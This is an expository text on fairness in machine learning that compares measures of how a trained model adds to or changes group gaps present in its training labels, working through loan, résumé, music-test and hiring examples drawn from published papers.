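In the same year that Ashurst and colleagues defined introduced effects, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, defined a close relative and called it induced discrimination. Their running example is a model of loan interest rates. Fair clerks set the rate at

β₀ − x₁

where β₀ is a base rate and x₁ is the applicant's relative salary. Other clerks discriminate by race and set it at

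β₀ − x₁ − z

where z is positive for white applicants and negative for everyone else. Neither rule uses the applicant's zip code, x₂, which takes higher values in wealthier neighbourhoods.

A linear model that trains on the discriminating clerks' rates and receives all three variables learns their rule exactly, with no weight on the zip code. If the developer drops race, the model instead learns

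β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

where r is the correlation between zip code and race. (This takes both variables to have mean zero and the same variance, and salary to be unrelated to either.) It is the omitted-variable formula with β = 0, γ = −1 and δ = r. Grabowicz and colleagues compare the result to redlining, the practice of denying loans by neighbourhood as a way of denying them by race. A prejudiced clerk who handles online applications and can't see the applicant's race might use the zip code on purpose. The model arrives at the same kind of rule because it fits the data best.

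Grabowicz and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with yes/no decisions. The chance of a positive decision rose equally with two ordinary features and with the protected attribute. They then increased the correlation between the attribute and one of the features, keeping the other feature unrelated to both, and trained logistic regression models with and without the attribute. When they dropped the attribute, the influence of the correlated feature grew as the correlation grew, although its role in the true decisions never changed. They found the same pattern with two measures of influence, including the widely used SHAP method, which divides a model's output among its inputs. The simulation is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to linear models with squared loss, though logistic regression is closely related to them.

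Their formal definition compares what a feature does in two processes, the original decisions and the model. Hold the protected attribute fixed, change the feature from x to x′ by intervention, and record the average change in the outcome. The model induces discrimination via that feature if, for some values, the change differs between the original process and the model, and the feature is statistically associated with the attribute. In the résumé example, switching the degree from mathematics to statistics changes the reviewers' score by 0 and the model's by −1.2, and degree is associated with gender, so the model induces discrimination via degree. (Strictly, the definition starts from decisions free of discrimination, which neither the résumé labels nor the discriminating clerks' rates are. The comparison comes out the same with fair reviewers or fair clerks, because degree and zip code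 have no influence under their rules either.)

The main difference between induced discrimination and an introduced effect is that an introduced effect through a feature requires a causal route from the attribute to that feature, while induced discrimination does not. Grabowicz and colleagues draw the link between race and zip code as a dashed line and make no assumption about its direction or origin. The two definitions could disagree about the Broward County recidivism data, where age and race may be associated without race causing age. If a model that lacked race put extra weight on youth because of this association, it would induce discrimination via age, but the introduced effect via age would be zero. Young defendants of every race would get the same inflated scores however the association arose, which counts in favour of the broader definition. An auditor using that definition also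 doesn't have to settle whether race "causes" where someone lives. Grabowicz and colleagues do still make a causal assumption, which is that no hidden factors confound the decisions.

Under the definition of Grabowicz and colleagues, a model also fails if it changes a feature's influence in any other way, including by reducing or reversing it. In the earlier case, the model reversed the reviewers' slight preference for statistics. The introduced effect was zero, but the model fails under this definition because the influence of a statistics degree went from +0.6 to −0.6.

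A change in a coefficient doesn't measure how much the gap between groups changes. In the loan example, the weight on zip code is r, but zip code restores only r² of the racial gap. With a correlation of 0.3, zip code gets 30% of the weight that race had and restores 9% of the gap. An introduced effect measures the restored gap, provided that race influences where people live.

Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, later argued that causal accounts of discrimination fail to capture induced discrimination because they set no limit on the influence that can pass along an approved route. This is a fair criticism of methods that sort routes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but it does not apply to the introduced effect, which limits the influence along each route to the amount present in the labels.

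## Why comparing overall group gaps can miss the effect

An auditor who has the labels, the predictions and each person's gender can compare the two group gaps without drawing a causal graph. Ashurst and colleagues call the result introduced total variation:

ITV = |TV(Ŷ)| − |TV(Y)|

Total variation is the difference between two groups' averages, so this formula gives the size of the gap in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the labels. The result is positive if the model widened the gap, zero if it reproduced the gap and negative if it narrowed the gap. The formula for an introduced effect has the same form but uses effects along chosen routes instead of overall gaps.

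### The music test

Ashurst and colleagues show what the measure can detect with an example adapted from *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019). A model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course, and its only input is the result of an early test. Equal numbers of men and women take both tests, and half of each group has high musical aptitude. On the final test, 95% of the able students and 5% of the less able ones pass, regardless of gender. The early test puts able women at a disadvantage, since 10% of them fail it while every able man passes. Among the less able students, 5% of each gender pass the early test.

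Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 525 men (500 able, 25 less able) and 475 women (450 able, 25 less able) pass the early test. Of the 1,000 who pass, 950 are able, so the share who go on to pass the final test is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Of the 1,000 who fail, 50 are able, so the share is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Under squared loss, the best predictor outputs these two numbers.

Half of the men and half of the women pass the final test, so the labels have no gap. The predictions average 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women. Failing the early test lowers a student's prediction by 0.81, and women fail it 5 percentage points more often, which gives a gap of 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.0405. Introduced total variation is therefore about 0.04.

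In this case, the overall comparison correctly measures the introduced effect. Gender has no effect on the labels by any route and affects the predictions only through the early test, so the introduced effect through that test is also 0.0405. The labels here are fair and the bias is in a feature, whereas in the résumé example the reviewers were biased. All 50 able students who failed the early test are women. A model whose only input is the test result has to give them the same 0.095 as everyone else who failed.

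### Why the résumé model passes

In the résumé example, reviewers score women 2 points lower than men regardless of degree, and the model sees only the degree. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points in the labels to 0.72 in the predictions. Introduced total variation is 0.72 − 2 = −1.28, which looks like an improvement even though the introduced effect through degree is +0.72. Ashurst and colleagues point out that introduced total variation would not identify this problem.

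The two results differ because the overall gap sums the effects along all routes. The reviewers' 2-point effect was a direct effect of gender on score. The model has no direct route from gender to score, so that effect disappears, but the new effect through degree adds 0.72 points back to the gap. An auditor who looks at just the totals sees only a net reduction.

In this set-up introduced total variation can never be positive. Let g be the reviewers' adjustment for gender and R the share of gender's variance that the features predict. The gap in the labels has size |g|. The gap in the predictions has size R|g|, and all of it is an introduced effect. So:

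Introduced effect = R|g|

ITV = R|g| − |g| = −(1 − R)|g|

R cannot exceed 1, so the second quantity is at most zero. If 90% of each degree's graduates are of one gender, the introduced effect is 1.28 and introduced total variation is −0.72. If all the mathematicians are men and all the statisticians are women, the introduced effect reaches 2 and introduced total variation is zero. In that case the model has moved the reviewers' entire penalty from gender onto degree, but under the overall comparison this counts as a gap the model merely reproduced.

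The measure rises as the introduced effect rises, so an auditor could use it to rank several models of this kind. But a value of zero does not show that a model has no introduced effect, so zero is unreliable as a pass mark.

The overall comparison is still useful if the only question is whether to replace these reviewers with this model, but it does not help interpret the remaining 0.72. An employer who regards degree as a legitimate criterion would probably attribute that gap to a difference in qualifications, although the reviewers valued the two degrees equally. The same problem arises in the version with fair labels, where reviewers respond to coding experience instead of gender. The gap falls from 1 point to 0.36, so introduced total variation is −0.64 while the introduced effect is 0.36.

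Even equal gaps can come from entirely different routes. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two hypothetical universities where 70% of the men and 50% of the women apply to the same group of departments. At one university, those departments admit 80% of applicants and the others 10%, and no committee considers gender. At the other, the department makes no difference, and the committees admit 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap is 14 percentage points at both. If the first university's decisions were the labels and a model decided like the second university, introduced total variation would be zero, although the model would have introduced a direct effect of 14 points. (Ordinary training would not produce such a model, because it would predict the labels badly. The example only shows how little the totals reveal.)

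### Effects that cancel

Now suppose the music model receives gender as well as the early result. The best predictor then predicts the pass rate for each combination of gender and early result. The 475 men who failed the early test are all less able, so their predicted chance of passing the final test is 0.05. The 525 women who failed include 50 able ones, which raises their predicted chance to 0.136.

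| Group | Students | Prediction without gender | Prediction with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who passed the early test | 525 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Men who failed it | 475 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Women who passed it | 475 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Women who failed it | 525 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| All men | 1,000 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| All women | 1,000 | 0.480 | 0.500 |

(These figures follow from the stated probabilities. The table in the paper by Ashurst and colleagues has 0.703 for women who passed when gender is not an input, and 0.01 for men who failed when it is. Both look like misprints.)

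The gap in the predictions is now zero, the same as in the labels. Under squared loss, a best predictor that receives gender always reproduces the gap in the labels, by a theorem that a later section explains. The effect through the early test is still there. With men as the baseline, it is the difference that the test makes to a man's prediction, multiplied by the difference in pass rates:

(0.907 − 0.050) × (0.475 − 0.525) = −0.043

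The direct effect goes the other way. If the model treated the men as women but left their early results alone, their average prediction would rise from 0.500 to 0.538, so the direct effect is +0.038. Neither effect exists in the labels, so the model introduced both, yet the introduced total variation is zero. Adding gender even made the effect through the early test slightly larger than the 0.0405 it had before, at least with men as the baseline.

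The two effects do not add up to zero because the adjustment for gender depends on the test result. Being treated as a woman adds 0.086 for a student who failed and subtracts 0.005 for one who passed. Women fail more often, so weighting the adjustment by women's results instead of men's gives an average of 0.043, which exactly cancels the effect through the test. Plečko and Bareinboim account for this by writing the gap as the direct effect of switching from man to woman minus the indirect effect of switching back, both of which are 0.038 here.

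It is fair to ask whether this cancellation is a problem. The direct effect corrects for a biased test, and an examiner who knew about the bias would also give women who failed some extra credit. The averages by ability make it look less like a remedy:

| Group | Average prediction without gender | Average prediction with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Able men | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Able women | 0.824 | 0.826 |
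| Less able men | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Less able women | 0.136 | 0.174 |

The early test harms able women, and they still score 0.081 below equally able men. The overall gap closes because less able women now score 0.081 above equally able men. The inputs don't show which of the women who failed are able, so the model cannot do better with them. Ashurst and colleagues add that able women who passed the early test may feel unfairly treated, because the model scores them slightly lower when it uses their gender.

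An association that gender does not cause can also cancel out gender's effect. In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company hires accountants on the basis of a test. Older candidates do better on it, and women do better than men of the same age, but the women who apply are younger on average because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The effect of gender through the test raises women's chance of an offer by 14 percentage points, and the association with age lowers it by 14 points, so the hiring rates are equal. Whether this is acceptable depends on why women leave. If they move willingly to other work, it may be acceptable, but if bad treatment drives them out, the equal rates hide an injustice.

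A developer who forces the overall gap to zero makes the separate effects cancel exactly. Plečko and Bareinboim considered linear causal models with randomly drawn coefficients and, for each, the most accurate linear predictor with no overall gap. They proved that its direct, indirect and spurious effects have zero probability of all being zero. (A spurious effect is an association that the attribute does not cause.) They also applied three standard methods for closing the gap to the Broward County recidivism data. All three substantially reduced the gap between white and non-white defendants, but the separate effects did not all go to zero. These results concern effects in the predictions, without subtracting the effects in the labels, but they still show that equal average predictions are weak evidence about the effect along any single route.

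Averages can hide an effect even along a single route. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) gives an example of what it calls masked discrimination, in which a rule admits the high-scoring candidates of one group and the low-scoring candidates of the other. Half of each group is high-scoring, so the admission rates are equal. Switching any candidate's group reverses the decision, but this helps half the candidates and hurts the other half, so the average direct effect is also zero. An introduced effect is also a difference between averages, so measuring it would not reveal this influence. An auditor would have to measure the effect of switching the group separately for high and low scorers.

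### Effects that change sign

The introduced effect can also miss a reversal in direction because it compares only sizes. In an earlier case, the model turned a small advantage for women into a disadvantage of the same size, and the introduced effect was zero. With a stronger preference for statistics, the introduced effect is negative.

Suppose the reviewers value statistics at 6 and mathematics at 5, and adjust for gender as before. Most statisticians are women, so the effect through degree on the labels is 1 × 0.6 = +0.6, in women's favour. The model scores mathematics 5.6 and statistics 5.4, so the effect through degree on its predictions is −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12, against women. The introduced effect is 0.12 − 0.6 = −0.48, which is a reduction under the definition. But women have lost an advantage they had earned through their degrees and now have a small disadvantage.

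Subtracting the effects with their signs shows the shift:

PSE(Ŷ) − PSE(Y) = −0.12 − 0.6 = −0.72

The table gives the same calculation for other valuations of the two degrees. The gender adjustment and the gender split stay the same throughout.

| Value of mathematics / statistics | Effect through degree on labels | Effect through degree on predictions | Introduced effect | Signed difference | Introduced total variation |
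|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 / 4.5 | −0.60 | −1.32 | +0.72 | −0.72 | −1.28 |
| 5 / 5 | 0 | −0.72 | +0.72 | −0.72 | −1.28 |
| 5 / 6 | +0.60 | −0.12 | −0.48 | −0.72 | −1.28 |
| 3.5 / 6.5 | +1.80 | +1.08 | −0.72 | −0.72 | +0.88 |

The signed difference is −0.72 because, in every row, the model marks statistics down by 1.2 relative to mathematics and the share of women who take statistics is 0.6 higher than the share of men. Whether this markdown increases or reduces the size of the effect through degree depends on what the reviewers thought of the degrees.

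In the last row, the two unsigned measures disagree in the opposite direction from before. The reviewers value statistics so highly that women's degrees almost make up for the direct penalty for being women, leaving a gap of only 0.2 in the labels. The model drops that penalty, so women come out 1.08 ahead. Introduced total variation is positive, although the effect through degree became smaller.

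The signed difference is also limited, because it has the same value whether the model deepened a disadvantage, as in the first row, or took away part of an advantage, as in the last. Some people would object more to the first. An auditor can preserve this distinction by reporting both effects with their signs. The equality test that Plečko and Bareinboim proposed for acceptable routes amounts to requiring a signed difference of zero, and all four rows fail it.

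### Separation and sufficiency

An auditor might hope to detect introduced effects with two older fairness criteria that also compare predictions with labels. Separation requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute among people with the same label. For yes/no decisions, this means that error rates are equal across groups. For example, a lending model must reject the same share of men and women among those who would repay, and the same share among those who would not. Sufficiency requires the label to be independent of the attribute among people with the same prediction. Among applicants to whom the model gives a 70% chance of repaying, for instance, men and women should repay at the same rate.

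Ashurst and colleagues proved that separation rules out positive introduced total variation when the labels are yes/no and the predictions lie between 0 and 1. The proof is short. Under separation, everyone with a label of 1 has the same average prediction whatever their gender. Call it h₁, and let h₀ be the average for a label of 0. The groups' average predictions can then differ only because the groups have different shares of 1s:

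TV(Ŷ) = (h₁ − h₀) × TV(Y)

Both h₁ and h₀ lie between 0 and 1, so the gap in the predictions is no larger than the gap in the labels. By the same argument with Y and Ŷ swapped, sufficiency rules out negative introduced total variation when the predictions are yes/no and the labels lie between 0 and 1.

Figures from the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts used in Broward County, illustrate the second result. Chiappa and Isaac recount that about 52% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, while the tool classed 58% and 33% as medium or high risk. If reoffending is the label, the gap grew from 13 percentage points in the labels to 25 in the predictions, so introduced total variation was about +12 points. Sufficiency roughly held, since black and white defendants within each risk category reoffended at about the same rate. Separation clearly failed, since the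 tool classed 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, against 23.5% of the white ones.

The converse of each result is false. The music model that uses gender as an input has no introduced total variation, but it violates separation. Among students who pass the final test, its predictions average 0.866 for men and 0.793 for women. Among those who fail, they average 0.134 for men and 0.207 for women.

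Separation holds trivially in the résumé example. Every applicant with a label of 6 is a man and every applicant with a label of 4 is a woman, so gender does not vary among people with the same label, and the predictions cannot depend on it. If the labels 4 and 6 become 0 and 1, the model's scores become 0.2 and 0.8, and the first result then confirms that introduced total variation cannot be positive. An auditor who relied on separation would pass the model because the reviewers discriminated so consistently. If they had given even a few women a 6 regardless of degree, separation would fail, because most of those women would have statistics degrees and get 4.4 from the model, while most men with the same label would get 5.6.

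Separation is also violated in the version with fair labels, where the reviewers respond to coding experience. Applicants who can code all have a label of 6, but the model's average score for them is 5.18 for men and 4.82 for women. Testing for separation therefore detects the introduced effect when the reviewers are fair, but not when gender alone determines their scores.

Sufficiency fails in the original résumé example. Among applicants the model scores at 5.6, the men have labels of 6 and the women have labels of 4. But sufficiency is not a reliable test for introduced effects, because a predictor can satisfy it and still have them. Plečko and Bareinboim showed that a predictor satisfies sufficiency if it receives the attribute and the other relevant features and learns the true probability of the outcome from them. The music model with gender as an input is such a predictor, and it has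 introduced effects along two routes. The failure in the résumé example shows that gender still helps to predict the label once the model's score is known, but not which route carries gender's influence into the score.

Chiappa and Isaac raise a more basic objection to using either criterion when the labels are unfair. A model that reproduced every label perfectly would satisfy both criteria and pass on all of the unfairness in the labels. In Broward County, the label was in practice rearrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. The objection applies equally to introduced total variation and introduced effects. Both measure only what the model adds to the labels, so both are zero for a perfect copy, even if the labels are unfair.

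### The same comparison in bits

The results about separation and sufficiency have a more general form that does not require yes/no outcomes. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Z), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z. It is zero if X and Z are independent. If men and women are equally common, a variable that reveals everyone's gender has one bit of information about gender, the maximum. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Z | W), measures the same thing among people with the same value of W, averaged over those values.

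Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, used these quantities to measure how far a model departs from each criterion. The separation gap is I(Ŷ; A | Y) and the sufficiency gap is I(Y; A | Ŷ). They called I(Y; A), the information about the attribute in the labels, the legacy term, because no choice of model can change it. Ashurst and colleagues subtracted the legacy from the information in the predictions and named the result introduced mutual information. It equals the difference between the two gaps:

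I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

This follows from adding up the information that the label and the prediction jointly carry about the attribute in two different orders. The total is I(Y; A) + I(Ŷ; A | Y) if we start with the label, and I(Ŷ; A) + I(Y; A | Ŷ) if we start with the prediction. Setting these equal and rearranging gives the identity. Since neither gap can be negative, introduced mutual information is at most the separation gap and at least the negative of the sufficiency gap.

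In the résumé example, gender can be determined exactly from the labels, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. The model's scores contain only 0.28 bits, because the people who receive each score are 80% one gender and 20% the other. Introduced mutual information is therefore 0.28 − 1 = −0.72 bits. (The match with the 0.72-point introduced effect is a coincidence.) The separation gap is zero and the sufficiency gap is 0.72 bits, as the identity requires. This measure therefore misses the introduced effect here, as introduced total variation does.

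Introduced mutual information detects cancellation better than introduced total variation does. The music labels contain no information about gender, and when the model does not receive gender, its predictions contain about 0.002 bits. When the model does receive gender, all four outputs are different, so anyone who sees a prediction can tell the student's gender. Introduced mutual information then rises to 1 bit, while introduced total variation falls to zero. But the size of the mutual information means little. Outputs of 0.907 and 0.903 reveal gender as completely as outputs of 1 and 0 would, though hardly any student would care about a difference of 0.004.

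Violations of separation and sufficiency can also offset each other. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) describes a hiring model that approves only the qualified candidates from one group and only the unqualified candidates from the other. Both groups have the same share of qualified candidates. Approval rates are equal and the separation and sufficiency gaps are both 1 bit, so introduced mutual information is zero.

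Hamman and Dutta isolate the information about the attribute that is in the prediction but not in the label. This quantity seems close to what "introduced" should mean, but it can never exceed the separation gap, so it is zero for the résumé model. The model's scores contain no information about gender that was not already in the reviewers' scores.

No measure that uses only gender, label and prediction can distinguish the résumé model from a model with no introduced effect through degree. Imagine a second model that receives gender and ignores the degree. It gives each man a score of 5.6 with probability 0.8 and 4.4 otherwise, and each woman 5.6 with probability 0.2 and 4.4 otherwise. Gender, label and prediction then occur together in the same proportions as with the résumé model, so the group gaps, separation, sufficiency and mutual information are identical. But the introduced effect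 through degree is 0.72 for the résumé model and zero for the second model, whose score would not change if an applicant's degree changed.

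## Yes/no decisions and imperfect training as further sources

In the examples so far, the model introduced an effect because it lacked a variable that influenced the labels. A model that receives every such variable can still introduce an effect if it has to give yes/no answers, or if training doesn't find the best predictor.

### The hiring test

Ashurst and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. The pass rate is 51% for mathematics graduates and 49% for statistics graduates, regardless of gender. As in the résumé example, 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied mathematics. So 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass, a gap of 0.012.

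The model receives only the degree, but adding gender would not improve its predictions, because men and women with the same degree pass at the same rate. Under squared loss, the best predictor outputs 0.51 for mathematics graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates, so the gap between men's and women's average scores is 0.012, the same as in the labels. Under zero-one loss, the best predictor gives the more likely answer, which is "pass" for every mathematics graduate and "fail" for every statistics graduate. It predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 0.6. Gender affects these predictions only through degree, so the introduced effect through degree is 0.6 − 0.012 = 0.588, and introduced total variation is the same.

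These decisions are wrong for 49% of applicants, while passing everyone would be wrong for 50% and leave no gap. Zero-one loss counts only errors, so minimising it selects the first rule, however small its advantage in accuracy.

A developer who trains with squared loss and then rounds the scores at 0.5 gets the same decisions. Ashurst and colleagues note that accepting each applicant at random, with a probability equal to the score, would keep the gap at 0.012. In this example, the lottery would raise the error rate only from 49% to 49.98%. The increase is larger when the model is confident. At a score of 0.9, rounding is wrong 10% of the time and the lottery 18%. The lottery would also treat identical applicants differently. The problem with rounding does not arise if the output is a quantity, such as an insurance payout, because nobody needs to round it.

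Rounding can also undo the benefit of giving a model the protected attribute. When the music model received gender, the gap in its scores closed, partly because women who failed the biased early test scored 0.136 and men who failed it scored 0.050. Both scores round to "fail", and the scores of everyone who passed the early test round to "pass". The decisions therefore match the results of the early test, which 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women passed. The gap in decisions is 0.05, slightly more than the 0.04 gap in the scores of the model without gender.

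### The margin complement

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separate what rounding contributes from what was already in the scores. They define the margin complement as the rounded decision minus the score:

M = Ŷ − S

The margin complement is Ŷ − S, where S is the score and Ŷ is 1 if S reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. In the simplest example, a company has hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants, and its model receives only gender. Every man has a score of 0.51 and a margin complement of +0.49, and every woman has a score of 0.49 and a margin complement of −0.49. If the company follows the rounded scores, it hires all the men and none of the women. Of this 100-percentage-point gap, 2 points come from the scores and 98 from the margin complement.

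Each person's decision is the sum of their score and their margin complement, so effects along any route add up in the same way:

PSE(Ŷ) = PSE(S) + PSE(M)

Plečko and Bareinboim also proved that the best score under squared loss has the same effects as the label along every route if the model receives the attribute, the mediators and any confounding variables, and no hidden factor confounds the effects. The music model does not meet these conditions because aptitude influences both tests and the model does not receive it. When these conditions hold, PSE(M) is exactly the effect that rounding adds along a route.

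They extend the hiring example with a mediator, whether the applicant has a PhD. Suppose that the chance of being hired, in past decisions made by people, was

0.1 + 0.05 (if male) + 0.5 (if PhD)

and that 50% of the women and 70% of the men have a PhD. The model receives both gender and PhD and learns these chances exactly.

| Group | Share of that gender | Score | Decision | Margin complement |
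|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women without a PhD | 50% | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Men without a PhD | 30% | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Women with a PhD | 50% | 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 |
| Men with a PhD | 70% | 0.65 | 1 | +0.35 |

With men as the baseline, the effects are:

Through the PhD, on the labels: 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.10

Through the PhD, on the decisions: 1 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.20

Direct, on the labels: −0.05

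Direct, on the decisions: 0

Rounding doubles the effect through the PhD, because having one raises the score by 0.5 but changes the decision from no to yes. It erases the direct effect, because 0.05 is never enough to carry anyone across the threshold. The introduced effect through the PhD is 0.10, although the model receives gender and its scores are perfect. The overall gap grows only from 0.15 to 0.20, so introduced total variation is 0.05, half the introduced effect. (For these numbers, the formula that Plečko and Bareinboim print gives a gap of 0.30 in the decisions, including a direct effect of 0.10. Their own equations give 0.20 and no direct effect.)

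### When rounding shrinks a gap

Rounding turns the difference between two scores into 1 if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold and into 0 otherwise, so its effect depends on where the threshold lies. An employer might move the threshold away from 0.5 because hiring a bad candidate is worse than missing a good one, or because it has few places. The table shows the results of applying several thresholds to the scores from the PhD example.

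| Threshold | Women hired | Men hired | Effect through PhD | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original labels) | 35% | 50% | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 50% | 100% | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 70% | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0% | 70% | −0.20 | −0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At thresholds of 0.05 and 0.70, everyone gets the same decision and both effects disappear. Plečko and Bareinboim call such a reduction bias amelioration. At 0.62, the threshold falls between the predictions for women and men with PhDs, and the direct effect grows from 5 points to 70.

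Real models usually have many features, so their scores are spread out rather than bunched at four values. If switching gender along some route lowers everyone's score by a small amount δ, the share of people accepted falls by about δ × f(t), where f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold. Rounding therefore amplifies a small effect if f(t) is above 1, the average density for scores between 0 and 1, and shrinks it if f(t) is below 1. If a model can barely tell applicants apart and spreads their scores evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the density is 5, so rounding at 0.5 multiplies the effect by five. If nearly all applicants are clearly good or clearly bad, few have scores near 0.5, so rounding shrinks the effect.

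Uninformative features can also make a classifier predict the more common answer more often than it occurs in the labels. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how often the best classifier predicts yes when the features follow bell curves with different averages for the two answers. If 75% of the labels are yes and the averages are half a standard deviation apart, it predicts yes for about 99% of people. Correcting this excess would make the classifier less accurate.

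Raising a threshold can increase the ratio between two groups' error rates while shrinking the difference, so the choice of measure matters. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses census records to examine a screening rule that flags anyone who matches a set number of attributes. Asian and Pacific Islander men average 3.68 matches and Black women 1.49. With a threshold of three matches, their false-alert rates are 69.6% and 16.9%, a ratio of about 4. With a threshold of seven, the rates are 7.7% and 0.1%, a ratio of about 107 (calculated from unrounded rates), but the difference falls from 53 percentage points to less than 8. Total variation and introduced effects are both differences, so they would show an improvement. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) likewise derives exponential growth in relative inequality when few places are available, and tests the idea on risk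 scores for breast cancer deaths and child welfare cases. Both papers compare whole groups and do not separate routes.

### Errors that differ between groups

Actual training can fall short of the best predictor, and the resulting errors may affect one group more than another. For yes/no answers, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, derived how the errors change the overall gap:

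TV(Ŷ) − TV(Y) = (FP₁ − FN₁) − (FP₀ − FN₀)

FP is the share of a group that wrongly gets a yes, FN is the share that wrongly gets a no, and the subscripts stand for the two groups. A wrong yes raises a group's yes rate, and a wrong no lowers it. The gap between two groups' yes rates can therefore grow even when both have equally many errors, if the errors are mostly wrong yeses in one group and mostly wrong nos in the other.

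Zhang and colleagues tested whether removing a gender gap from the training labels would also remove it from the predictions. They fitted a causal model to US census data on income, used it to generate training sets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 people, and changed labels until men and women had almost equal rates of high income. Decision trees trained on the corrected labels still produced average gaps of 0.068, 0.067 and 0.061. Using twenty times as much data barely narrowed the gap, which suggests that scarce data was not the main cause. The trees gave yes/no answers, so rounding may have caused the gap. The experiment measured the total effect of gender and did not show how much came through each route.

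### Models that cannot use what they receive

A model can receive gender and still be too simple to use it. Suppose that the résumé reviewers value mathematics at 7 and statistics at 3, and again add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. The model is a decision tree that can split applicants only once, by degree or by gender. Splitting by degree leaves an average squared loss of 0.64, and splitting by gender leaves 2.56, so training selects degree. The tree scores mathematics 7.6 and statistics 2.4, a difference of 5.2 instead of the reviewers' 4. The extra 1.2 produces an introduced effect of 0.72, the same as when gender was missing. A tree that could split each group again would reproduce the labels exactly, with no introduced effect.

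Regularisation can cause a milder version of the problem. It adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, to stop a model from fitting noise. For example, the original reviewers value both degrees at 5, and a linear model trained on their labels receives gender and degree, each coded as +1 or −1. Without a penalty, the model puts a weight of −1 on being a woman and none on degree, which matches the labels. With a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of the squared weights, the weights become −0.78 on being a woman and −0.11 on having a statistics degree. Squaring penalises one large weight more than two smaller ones, and the model can use degree as a partial substitute for gender because the two are correlated.

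This model scores statistics graduates 0.22 below mathematics graduates of the same gender. The effect through degree is −0.13, and all of it is introduced. But the overall gap falls from 2 to 1.69.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) analysed this kind of penalised regression in models with many features. They compared a single model trained on two groups with separate models trained on each group, to see which produced the larger difference in test error between the groups. The shared model could enlarge the difference even when the groups were the same size and there were no misleading correlations. In their main simulations, this tended to happen when the model had more parameters than training examples, and the effect grew as they weakened the penalty, which roughly corresponds to training for longer. With fewer parameters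 than examples, the shared model usually reduced the difference.

They measure accuracy, but a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still have an introduced effect. In the original résumé example, the model's average squared error is 0.64 for both men and women, while its introduced effect through degree is 0.72. The theory can therefore help predict when training will produce a model that is less accurate for one group, but it does not identify which routes carry the errors.

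### Optimisers that overuse weak features

The training method can also matter. Leino and colleagues studied stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. In their simulations, the two labels were equally common, and the best classifier would have predicted them equally often. A couple of features were strong predictors, and many others were weak predictors that all pointed towards the same label.

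With little training data, gradient descent gave the weak features too much weight, and their combined effect made the classifier over-predict the label they pointed to. In a simulation with 1,000 weak features, it predicted that label 24 percentage points too often. The excess shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples. Other ways of fitting similar linear classifiers produced a smaller excess, so the optimiser caused at least part of it.

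Leino and colleagues measured how often a classifier predicts each label, without comparing protected groups. The mechanism would produce an introduced effect if gender influenced the weak features. For example, hobbies on a résumé might each weakly predict job performance and also differ between men and women. If the classifier gave them too much weight, the effect of gender through hobbies would be larger in the predictions than in the labels. The studies here do not test this case.

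### Image recognition, 2017 to 2019

Much of the early evidence for bias amplification came from models that label photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to identify an activity and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images but 16% in the model's predictions. Across activities, the share of whichever gender was more common in training was an average of 5 percentage points higher in the predictions. In a second task, with objects instead of activities, it was 3.6 points higher. The model chose the most likely combination of labels for each image, so rounding uncertain predictions to a single answer could explain part of the increase. If a picture leaves the cook's gender unclear and two-thirds of cooks are women, the most likely label is "woman" every time.

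In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models on images in which each label appeared equally often with men and with women. The models did not have to predict gender. The researchers measured how well a second model could guess the person's gender from the labels alone, and from the first model's outputs. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Balanced dataset | Correct guesses from labels | Correct guesses from model outputs |
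|---|---|---|
| Objects (COCO) | 53% | 63% |
| Activities (imSitu) | 54% | 75% |

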